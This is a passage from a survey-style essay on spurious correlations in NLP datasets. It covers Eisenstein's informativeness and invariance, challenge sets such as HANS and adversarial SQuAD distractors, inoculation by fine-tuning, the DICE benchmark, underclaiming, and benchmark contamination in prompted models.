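### Pizza, sushi and negation

Suppose that in a set of reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. The strict definition does not distinguish between these correlations. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out two differences. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who think "amazing" is an insult. And in "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

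Eisenstein therefore distinguishes two properties. A word is informative if its presence changes the odds of a label. The label is invariant to a word if changing only that word never changes the label. A miniature language shows that neither property determines the other.

Each sentence in a simplified version names a food (pizza or sushi), then has "was" or "wasn't", then "delicious" or "disappointing". The food has no effect on the sentiment. "Was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, and the other two combinations are negative. Three numbers describe how often people write each kind of sentence:

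- $\alpha$ links food to sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the two opposite pairings each have $(1-\alpha)/4$.
- $\beta_+$ is the share of positive sentences that use "was".
- $\beta_-$ is the share of negative sentences that use "was".

Half of all sentences are positive, so the chance that a sentence is positive, given one word in it, is

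$$P(+ \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

$$P(+ \mid \text{delicious}) = \frac{\beta_+}{\beta_+ + (1-\beta_-)}$$

$$P(+ \mid \text{wasn't}) = \frac{1-\beta_+}{(1-\beta_+) + (1-\beta_-)}$$

Four choices of the numbers give these results.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta_+$ | $\beta_-$ | Positive, given "pizza" | Positive, given "delicious" | Positive, given "wasn't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 50% |
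| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, "pizza" is informative, even though replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment. In the bottom row, no word is informative, but replacing "was" with "wasn't" always reverses the sentiment.

Only the bottom row is a competency problem, and half of its sentences contain a negation. The second row is closer to ordinary English, where people who enjoyed a meal usually call it delicious and seldom say that it wasn't disappointing, and it would be odd to call that a bias. A larger grammar would add more conditions like the one on negation, so Eisenstein expects real text to meet all of them very rarely.

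A model that understood the miniature language would get every sentence right in all four rows. A robust model therefore doesn't require uninformative words, and uninformative words don't guarantee one, because a model can still memorize pairs of words, as in Schwartz and Stanovsky's "very good" and "not bad" example.

But the worry behind competency problems still applies, because a word can have a causal effect on the label and still be a poor thing to rely on alone. The adjective helps to determine the sentiment, yet a model that used only the adjective would score 90% in the second row and 50% in the bottom row.

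Eisenstein would focus on cues that are informative but have no effect on the label, like "pizza", or an actor's name in a film review. These correlations depend on who happened to write the reviews, so they are more likely to change in another collection than the meaning of "delicious". No calculation on the data alone can identify them, because someone has to know that the name of a food or an actor doesn't make a review positive.

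Neither property singles out negation, the cue that first made many researchers suspicious of NLI datasets. In the miniature language, "wasn't" has the same status as "delicious" because changing either word reverses the sentiment.

### Words a model needs

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes the same difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary to the extent that replacing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. Spielberg's name in a review is neither. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary, because without it a reader couldn't tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise. It isn't sufficient, because many sentences with "not" don't contradict their premises.

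Solving a competency problem, as Gardner and colleagues define it, requires a model to use a word like "not" together with the words around it. Joshi and colleagues therefore disagree with them less than they suggest when they object that a model should depend on "not". The two groups disagree over whether researchers should make "not" uninformative in the data, and over what a model would gain if they did.

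Joshi and colleagues balanced MultiNLI's training data for two features: a "!!" that they had added themselves, mostly to neutral hypotheses, and high word overlap between premise and hypothesis, the cue HANS was built to test. For each feature, they trained RoBERTa either on examples with it or on examples without it, using equal numbers of each label, and tested it on the other group. Models did about equally well with and without "!!". But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data.

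High-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge, and balancing the labels teaches a model neither kind. The model may need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" when overlap is high, and that northern Canada is cold when overlap is low.

Removing a feature from a model can reduce its accuracy when the task requires that feature. Joshi and colleagues deleted chosen features from a model's internal representation. Deleting "!!" made little difference to accuracy, but deleting word overlap caused a large drop on the high-overlap pairs that weren't entailments. A model needs information about the words two sentences share to determine whether "the actor paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor".

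### How far balancing can go

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) found that balancing can still help. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write new NLI pairs. They then used the $z$-test to filter out pairs that contained the features most strongly tied to their label, including words, hypothesis length and word overlap. The first version of the generator copied SNLI's cues so closely that the filter rejected about 85% of its output, and they trained it further to avoid those cues.

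| BERT's training data | SNLI test | SNLI hard items | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 80.3% | 54.4% |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 90.7% | 81.8% | 62.6% |
| Filtered original plus filtered new pairs | 88.1% | 82.8% | 67.7% |

The first two columns are for models trained on SNLI, and the last is for models trained on MultiNLI. Filtering the original data as well produced the best scores on the hard items and HANS but the worst on the ordinary test. Some of what the filter removed was useful for predicting SNLI's labels, as expected under the strict definition.

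Schwartz and Stanovsky extend their argument about pairs of words to longer combinations. If the longest text in a dataset has $n$ words, then balancing every combination of up to $n$ words makes each complete text appear equally often with every label, so a model can learn nothing about the labels from the texts.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether complete balance would be desirable. In 2022, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" was Joe Biden, but the right answer changes if the question is about 2019 or the first season of *The West Wing*. A dataset balanced across such contexts would keep a model from learning the default answer, and people need defaults constantly because they leave so much unsaid. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they don't want models to fall back on.

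They would rather train models on more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let them decline to answer when a text is unclear. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film reviews, labeled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence. It isn't clear from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model could only output one of two labels.

Balancing data for one cue can also fail when a second cue is related to the answer. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was low or high, using images with a colored strip that usually indicated the answer. The network scored 93.7% when the color was informative and 71.7% when it wasn't. Training on balanced data closed the gap, with scores of 87.1% and 88.0%. They then added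 a green cross whose position was also related to the answer, and balanced only for color. Accuracy fell from 76.9% on data like the training set to 64.7% when neither cue was informative.

Schrouff and colleagues conclude that developers should work out what causes what in their data before balancing it. That is easy for digits and colored strips, but for text it would mean listing everything that influences both how people write and which label they choose.

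### Predicting reviews or testing English

Much of this disagreement comes from different aims. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers meant when they called a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers, they meant that it wouldn't hold on new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a person wouldn't have used it. Some papers gave several of these reasons. Only 4% used the standard statistical meaning, which is based on causation.

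Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and usually reflects what the developer wants. That goes slightly too far, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't turn praise into criticism in English, whatever the developer wants, though the developer's aim does determine which facts about the language matter.

Gardner and colleagues make the same point about the word "amazing". A film studio that wants to sort next month's reviews from one website into positive and negative should let its model use the word, and a random sample of that site's reviews is the right test. A researcher who wants to know whether the model understands how English expresses approval needs both positive and negative reviews that contain "amazing". A score on the random sample can therefore be good evidence for the studio but poor evidence for the researcher.

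The hypothesis-only network that accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" is a similar case. Under the strict definition, its cue is spurious because a single word is enough to predict the label. On Eisenstein's account, the cue has a causal basis because replacing "experts" with "the campaign" changes the correct label.

SNLI's cues are easier to judge. A film studio might want to classify new reviews, and the word "amazing" would help, but nobody needs to predict how SNLI's crowdworkers would label more sentence pairs. Learning the crowdworkers' habits therefore doesn't make a model more useful, which is probably why even researchers who accept "amazing" as a legitimate cue call those habits artifacts.

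The same difference in aims separates Linzen from Bowman and Dahl. A cue that works only because of how often people use a word is a distraction for Linzen's purpose, while Bowman and Dahl's lets a model learn stable patterns in the chosen kind of text. Those patterns still have to last. If reviewers started using "amazing" sarcastically, the studio could no longer use last year's held-out score to judge how well its model sorts new reviews.

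## What a failure on a challenge set shows about a model

Once researchers have identified a misleading cue, they can write a challenge set to expose models that rely on it. A model's failure on the set has at least four possible causes, which can combine, so it doesn't by itself show that the model can't handle the language involved.

| Possible cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't learn the skill | DAM ignores word order, so it can't tell who called whom | Train it on suitable examples and see whether it still fails |
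| The training data didn't require the skill | Few MultiNLI pairs contradict the overlap rule | Add some pairs that do and see whether the score rises |
| The test is flawed | The material is unfamiliar, or the labels are wrong | Give the model unaltered versions of the items, and test people |
| The training run was unlucky | Another run on the same data would have passed | Train the model many times |

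### Distractor sentences

In 2017, the best system had an F1 score of 84.7 on SQuAD, not far below the human score of 91.2. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that such systems often answered from whichever sentence shared the most words with the question. To test this, they ended each paragraph with an added sentence that seemed to answer the question but didn't.

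One question was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", chose the fake answer "Central Park", and combined them into the sentence "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar of such sentences, and other workers removed any that contradicted the real answer. This left up to five distractor sentences per question. In the main test, each system was scored on the distractor that led to its worst answer. An easier version used one distractor chosen at random.

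| | No distractor | Random distractor | Worst distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 published systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The distractors caused the systems' errors. Jia and Liang examined four systems, and when a distractor changed a system's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their errors were probably ordinary slips. Jia and Liang also read 100 distractors that had misled one system and found only one that a reader could take as answering the question, so faulty items can't explain the result.

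Most of the 13 points that people lost in the main test probably come from the scoring. A different group of three people answered each version of a question, and only the worst answer counted. If each group independently had a 92.6% chance of being right, all five would be right only about 68% of the time, even without distractors. A system that always gives the same answer to the same paragraph doesn't lose points this way, so the random version is the fairer comparison. In that version, the systems lost 28.8 points and people lost 3.4.

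Jia and Liang then retrained one system, BiDAF, on SQuAD's training data plus versions of it with distractors. Its score in the main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its ordinary SQuAD score barely changed. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original system. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a training method that avoids this by placing distractors in random positions and varying the fake answers.

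### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turn this kind of retraining into a way to diagnose failures. They start with a model that does well on its original test set but much worse on a challenge set. They continue training it on a small number of challenge examples and stop when its score on the original development data hasn't improved for five passes. Then they score it again on the original test set and on unseen challenge examples.

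| Challenge score | Original score | Liu and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original score | Stays the same | The original training data lacked variety |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model has a fundamental weakness |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has cues that the other lacks |

They applied the method to the models ESIM and DAM on five "stress tests" that another group had made from MultiNLI, and to BiDAF and another reading system on Jia and Liang's distractors.

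| Challenge set | How it differs from the original data | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs about quantities | Gap closes, original score falls |
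| SQuAD with distractors | Misleading sentence at the end | About 60% of the gap closes, original score falls |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, to close over 90% of the performance gap on the word overlap and negation tests. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that the two tests exposed an omission in the training data that was easy to fix. The result doesn't show that ESIM had learned anything about negation, since it could have closed the gap on that test by learning to ignore one odd phrase.

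"Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference" concluded from failures on its numerical reasoning set that models couldn't reason about numbers. But after training on only 100 examples from that set, too few to learn algebra from, ESIM did as well on it as on the original test set. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules get over 80% of the items right. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral". Both the original failure and the later success are therefore weak evidence of whether the model can do arithmetic.

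When the challenge score stays low after inoculation, "fundamental weakness" may be too strong a conclusion, because the model might still learn from a larger number of examples. On spelling errors, a version of ESIM that also took individual letters as input did no better after inoculation, so the problem isn't just that misspelled words are missing from ESIM's vocabulary. On length mismatch, ESIM had lost only 2.5 points before inoculation, so there was little to explain.

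The method also needs a challenge set with a reasonable balance of labels. In another of the stress tests, every item is a contradiction, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "contradiction". Later researchers also found conflicts between datasets. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that RoBERTa, inoculated with 100 to 300 altered examples of reasoning about tables, did better on altered items but worse on the original tests.

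### A hundred runs of BERT

Inoculation can't rule out chance as the cause of a failure if researchers train the model only once. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

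| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, overlap rule wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence rule wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent rule wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The differences were largest within the overlap items. Accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on subject-object swaps, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". It ranged from 4% to 76% on items like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which doesn't entail "The doctors saw the manager". Similarly, in an earlier experiment with much simpler data, fifty copies of one network all scored above 99% on held-out items, but their scores on one new test ranged from near zero to over 90%.

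Subject-object swap scores had a standard deviation of 17 points. If two research groups each trained one BERT, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 24 points ($17\sqrt{2}$), even though a paper would probably describe the two models identically. If each group averaged ten runs, that standard deviation would fall to about 8 points.

The BERT model in the original HANS paper happened to score somewhat lower than usual on some items. McCoy and colleagues reported 0% on subject-object swaps, compared with an average of 19% over 100 runs, and 16% on all the items where the overlap rule is wrong, compared with an average of 28%. Its scores on the other two groups of exceptions, 4% and 16%, were typical. Even the average run scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the main finding holds.

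BERT failed consistently on passives. No run scored above 4% on items testing whether the model recognizes that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers. The most likely explanation is that MultiNLI provided almost no training signal for this distinction. The failure was too consistent to be chance, and BERT was able to learn the distinction, because it got these items right after training on similar examples. On subject-object swaps, by contrast, the same training data sometimes produced a fairly good model and sometimes a very poor one.

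McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different solutions fit MultiNLI about equally well, and that training a low-bias model like BERT doesn't strongly favor any of them, so the one it reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study consistent with this, which sorted the 100 models by their overlap scores and found that the better and worse models occupied separate regions of low training error. McCoy, Min and Linzen propose stronger inductive biases or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

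Luck can also affect held-out scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on the paraphrase task MRPC. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but most of that came from the limited number of test items. The estimated standard deviation over the whole population of items was 0.21 points. The same estimate for the larger model was 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were better than others.

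Repeated runs can also help find doubtful labels. The 100 models all gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of MultiNLI's 9,815 development items. In one of these, the premise is that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The official label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report.

### Unfamiliar material

A model trained on encyclopedia articles may do badly on football reports because it has never read one. It would then score low on a challenge set about negation in football reports, however well it handled negation elsewhere. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) presents a benchmark designed to separate unfamiliarity with a kind of text from failure to understand the feature of language being tested.

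A program writes short reports of imaginary football matches, each in three versions. In the original version of one report, Naomi Daniel scores from 26 metres and Amanda Collins from 23, and the question is who scored the farthest goal. In the modified version, Daniel "almost" scores, so the answer becomes Collins. The control version leaves out the sentence about Daniel, which also makes the answer Collins. If a model gets the original and control versions right, it can handle the question and the style of writing. If it then gets the modified version wrong, it has probably failed to account for the word "almost".

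Let $O$, $M$ and $C$ be the sets of reports for which a model answers the original, modified and control versions correctly. The benchmark's score, called DICE, is

$$\text{DICE} = \frac{|O \cap M \cap C|}{|O \cap C|}$$

Suppose a model gets both the original and control versions right for 500 of 1,000 reports, and gets the modified version right for 75 of those 500. Its DICE is 75/500, or 15%, and the other 500 reports don't affect the score. If a model gets both the original and control versions right for very few reports, its DICE depends heavily on chance.

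The benchmark has 4,200 reports and no training set. Models can train on any other reading dataset, which follows Linzen's advice not to fine-tune on the benchmark. Schlegel and colleagues tested 12 kinds of model, each trained separately on SQuAD and three other datasets. The average DICE was 19%, and the best was 40%. People answered 87% of the modified versions correctly. The largest ALBERT model scored 94.4 F1 on SQuAD but had a DICE of 29%.

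When models failed on the modified version alone, they gave the answer to the original version 82% of the time. They were ignoring words like "almost", and weren't just confused by them. (A model can also depend on a cue without following it, which is why *Auditing Failure Attribution* recommends measuring accuracy as well as how often answers change with the cue.)

Models had seen words such as "almost" in training, since they occur in 5% to 22% of the passages in the four datasets. But when Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 questions where one of these words appeared near the answer, they found that it changed the answer to only one. In 4% of cases, the official answer was wrong because it didn't take the word into account. A model could therefore ignore these words and score almost as well on a held-out test.

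In *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) found that training on the benchmark's own kind of data quickly raises scores. On a simpler DICE without the control version, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD scored 11%. Adding 1,000 unmodified football reports to its training data made no real difference (9%), which suggests that unfamiliar material wasn't the main problem. Adding 1,000 reports that included modified ones raised its DICE score to around 90%, while its SQuAD score stayed about the same.

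Schlegel and colleagues found that the models had learned to ignore any sentence containing "almost", although by the rules of inoculation RoBERTa had now learned a skill that SQuAD's training data didn't teach. They tested this by moving "almost" to a place where it doesn't change the answer, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away." Models with a DICE of 94% got just 0.03% of these items right. Schlegel and colleagues therefore advise against training on challenge sets at all, and would accept improvements only from better architectures or from training data of a different origin.

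### Fair comparisons with people

Researchers usually check a challenge set by giving it to people. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people passing and the model failing isn't enough to show that the test is fair, because people and machines often take a test under different conditions.

The argument relies on a distinction from linguistics between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they do when tested). Most English speakers stumble over a sentence like "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away." They know the grammar but can't keep track of so many nested clauses. If they fail to understand a sentence in Mandarin, they may not know the language. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether someone lacks the knowledge or has it but failed to apply it.

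Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give machines human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Most of the examples come from vision. Image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they have to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance.

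People who take HANS bring everything they know about drawing conclusions, while BERT learned what "entailment" means only from MultiNLI, where the overlap rule nearly always works. A closer comparison would show people as much of a dataset as the models see, as Linzen suggested, and then test them on HANS. They would probably still do better than BERT, but nobody knows by how much.

Researchers can also overestimate how well people do on a challenge set. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Crowdworkers got 76% of HANS right, so judging a model against a perfect score would be anthropofabulation.

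Some differences between models and people remain even when both are tested under matching conditions. In one study that Firestone discusses, nine image networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching or whether one was inside the other, but stayed near chance when asked whether two shapes were the same. Firestone concludes that this was a real difference between those networks and people. The distinction between competence and performance also matters less to someone who wants to use a model, because a misread contract is a problem for the customer whether or not the system had the competence to read it properly.

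### Old failures and newer models

A failure on a challenge set can be real but out of date. Bowman uses the term "underclaiming" for when researchers imply that current systems are less capable than they are, and Jia and Liang's experiment is the main example. Bowman reports the later scores below, and the last row repeats Jia and Liang's results for people.

| System | Year | SQuAD | Random distractor | Worst distractor |
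|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |
| People | 2017 | 93 | 89 | 80 |

In two years, the shortfall from a perfect score on the worst distractors fell by about half, from 61 points to 31. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described systems in general. Bowman's most prominent example is Linzen's 2020 paper, which cites Jia and Liang to support the claim that when "current deep learning systems" are tested on unfamiliar data, "their behavior is unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". But Jia and Liang tested systems from before BERT-style pretraining, and those systems' failures couldn't establish how the systems of 2020 behaved.

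The criticism of the citation is fair, but other evidence supports Linzen's statement better. By 2020, BERT was known to score far below people on HANS, and results that range from 0% to 66% across nearly identical training runs are unpredictable. Adding a random distractor lowered even XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with about 3 for people. The weakness had shrunk a lot by 2019 but was still present.

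Part of the problem is that analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, though closer to two at another conference later that year. A reader of such papers compares the successes of new models with the failures of old ones, which can be badly misleading. On SuperGLUE's Winograd task, BERT did slightly worse than chance when given only a few examples, while DeBERTa, a later relative that researchers could have tested with nearly the same code, scored 96%.

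Bowman argues that understating what models can do causes practical harm. A company that can see its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their warnings about bias too. Governments and researchers may also fail to prepare for the effects of more capable systems.

Bowman suggests that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Successes don't need this rule, because developers deliberately carry them over from one generation of models to the next. Anyone reporting the HANS results would state that BERT-Base, a 2018 model far weaker than today's, failed a test written to expose three suspected heuristics.

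The original experiments are still just as valuable. The 2017 systems did take answers from irrelevant sentences, and their SQuAD scores did not reveal it. BERT-Base beat ReasoNet by 6 points on SQuAD, but by 22 when a random distractor was added. Without the challenge set, nobody would have known how much of this weakness pretraining had removed.

### What passing shows

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a low score can reveal a problem, but a high score can't rule one out. They say the same of challenge sets and ordinary test sets. They also cite Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, who used planted code words to show that a hypothesis-only check can miss a shortcut.

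*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* reports that a BERT classifier shown only the hypothesis got 70.1% of SNLI items right. When it was also shown the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the items that had seemed to require the whole premise ($4.5/29.9$). For example, given the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying," it correctly answered "contradiction", probably because people in SNLI's captions usually smile at cameras, though no reader would draw that conclusion from the word "camera" alone.

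No one can test for every possible shortcut. Feng and colleagues remark that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have rules that solved the task.

Still, passing a test is some evidence that a model has a skill, and failing one doesn't prove that the model lacks it, so the term "negative predictive power" overstates the contrast. The strength of either result as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the model had the skill and how likely it would be if it didn't. In the three invented tests that follow, we start out thinking a model is equally likely to understand passives or to rely on a shortcut.

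| Test | Passes if it has the skill | Passes if it uses a shortcut | Chance it has the skill after passing | After failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well designed, new to the model | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Same, but the model trained on similar items | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Unfamiliar material or bad labels | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

On the well-designed test, passing is fairly good evidence and failing is very strong evidence. A pass is almost worthless as evidence if the model was trained on similar items, as were the models that learned to skip every sentence containing "almost". A flawed test mainly weakens the evidence from a failure. The 20% in the third column is the figure that people who build challenge sets can change most, by adding items that a new shortcut would get wrong. Schlegel and colleagues did this by moving one word, and Jia and Liang by moving the distractor to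 the start of the paragraph.

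## Whether the argument applies to models that are prompted and not fine-tuned

Researchers fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI's labeled pairs, then scored it on MultiNLI's test set. A large language model usually gets only an instruction, perhaps a few solved examples, and the item to answer. Nothing in that prompt describes the habits of MultiNLI's crowdworkers, so Linzen's argument seems to lose a necessary step, in which the model learns those habits from the training pairs.

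The question hardly mattered while prompted models scored far below fine-tuned ones. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports that FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, scored 51.1% on MultiNLI without examples, while a fine-tuned model scored 92.2%. That gap has since closed. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) prompted OLMo 3 7B, a model about a twentieth of FLAN's size, and it scored 88.8%, compared with 87.8% for RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

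### Which premises survive

Linzen's argument assumes that the test items contain cues, that the model was trained on items with the same cues, and that it was not strongly biased toward the intended rule. It also assumes that the cues and the intended rule give different answers on too few test items for the score to show which the model learned.

Both assumptions about the test items still hold for prompted models. The MultiNLI items are the same, so a simple word-based classifier that sees only the hypothesis still gets 54.3% of them right. A model that understands the premise and the hypothesis can get nearly the same score as one that falls back on cues when unsure.

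The argument assumes that a model has been trained on the benchmark's training half. Prompting doesn't provide that training, but the model's earlier training may have included the same data or data much like it. The model may also have learned a weaker version of the cue from ordinary text, where "never" and "nobody" often appear in denials.

The assumption about preferences is harder to judge for prompted models. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI rewarded BERT for any rule that predicted the crowdworkers' labels, however crude. A prompted model relies on what it already associates with the word "entailment", which could be a sound idea of inference, a set of cues, or some of each.

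Prompting a model with MultiNLI items follows Linzen's rule against fine-tuning on the benchmark, but not his advice to have experts write the test items.

Examples in the prompt might play the role of training data, but they seem to work differently. Fine-tuned models do better on damaged tests when their training data is damaged in the same way. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI items without nouns rose from 72.8% to 77.7% when its training data had no nouns either. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead put five examples in OLMo 3's prompt, examples without nouns helped no more than ordinary ones.

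Examples in the prompt can still change how much a model relies on the premise. Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 their swapped-premise test, in which a model should change its answer when an unrelated sentence replaces the premise. GPT-3 changed its answer on 92.9% of MultiNLI items with no examples in the prompt, 66.0% with one example of each label, and 62.0% with three of each, even though its ordinary accuracy rose.

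Nine examples are too few to teach a model that "nobody" marks a contradiction. They may have made GPT-3 more likely to use an association it already had, or just less likely to answer "neutral". Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized MultiNLI. The effect also depended on the model and the dataset. Flan-T5-XL, which had trained on 1,836 tasks phrased as instructions, changed its answer about 99% of the time with or without examples, and GPT-3 changed its answer on nearly every item of the entailment task RTE.

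### Three senses of "unseen"

People often defend a test of a prompted model by saying that the model hasn't seen the items. That can mean three different things.

- An unseen item doesn't appear in the model's training data, even as a close copy.
- An unseen source is a process that produced none of the training data. MultiNLI's crowdworkers, following their instructions, are one source.
- An unseen pairing is a combination of cue and correct answer that the training data gave the model little reason to expect, such as "nobody" in a hypothesis that the premise entails.

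| Model and test | Unseen items? | Unseen source? | Unseen pairings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, tested on MultiNLI | Yes | No | No |
| The same BERT, tested on the HANS items that break a heuristic | Yes | Yes | Very nearly |
| A prompted language model, tested on MultiNLI | Often unknown | Often unknown | Depends on its earlier training |

A held-out test guarantees only that its items are unseen, but Linzen argues for testing on unseen pairings. Contamination checks usually search the training data for test items, so even a clean result doesn't show that the pairings are unseen. Using an unseen source doesn't guarantee this either, because a new source can repeat old pairings, as GPT-4 did when it followed SNLI's instructions and reproduced the crowdworkers' habits.

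### Training on the test task

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Examples include adding instructions and answers to the pretraining text, rewriting documents as questions, and choosing the mix of pretraining data by how much it raises benchmark scores. They don't regard these practices as cheating, and they doubt anyone could prevent them.

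They tested 56 base models, which lack chatbot training, on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computing used for pretraining, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $c_e$ is the point below which models do no better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy for the same amount of computing.

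That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead fell to 0.5 points on each. They also recreated the lead by fine-tuning only some of the older models.

Memorized test items could also have produced the original lead, so the format of the questions was changed. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt includes all the options and the model picks one. In the "cloze" format, the prompt includes only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation.

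| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

A model that had memorized the answers should have an advantage in either format. The newer models had one only when the questions included the options, which suggests that they had become better at multiple-choice questions in general. Equal scores after equal training show that the newer models' lead was easy to acquire, but it may still be useful, since people want models that can answer a question in the form they ask it. (The first MMLU lead and the one in the table differ slightly because they come from separate analyses.)

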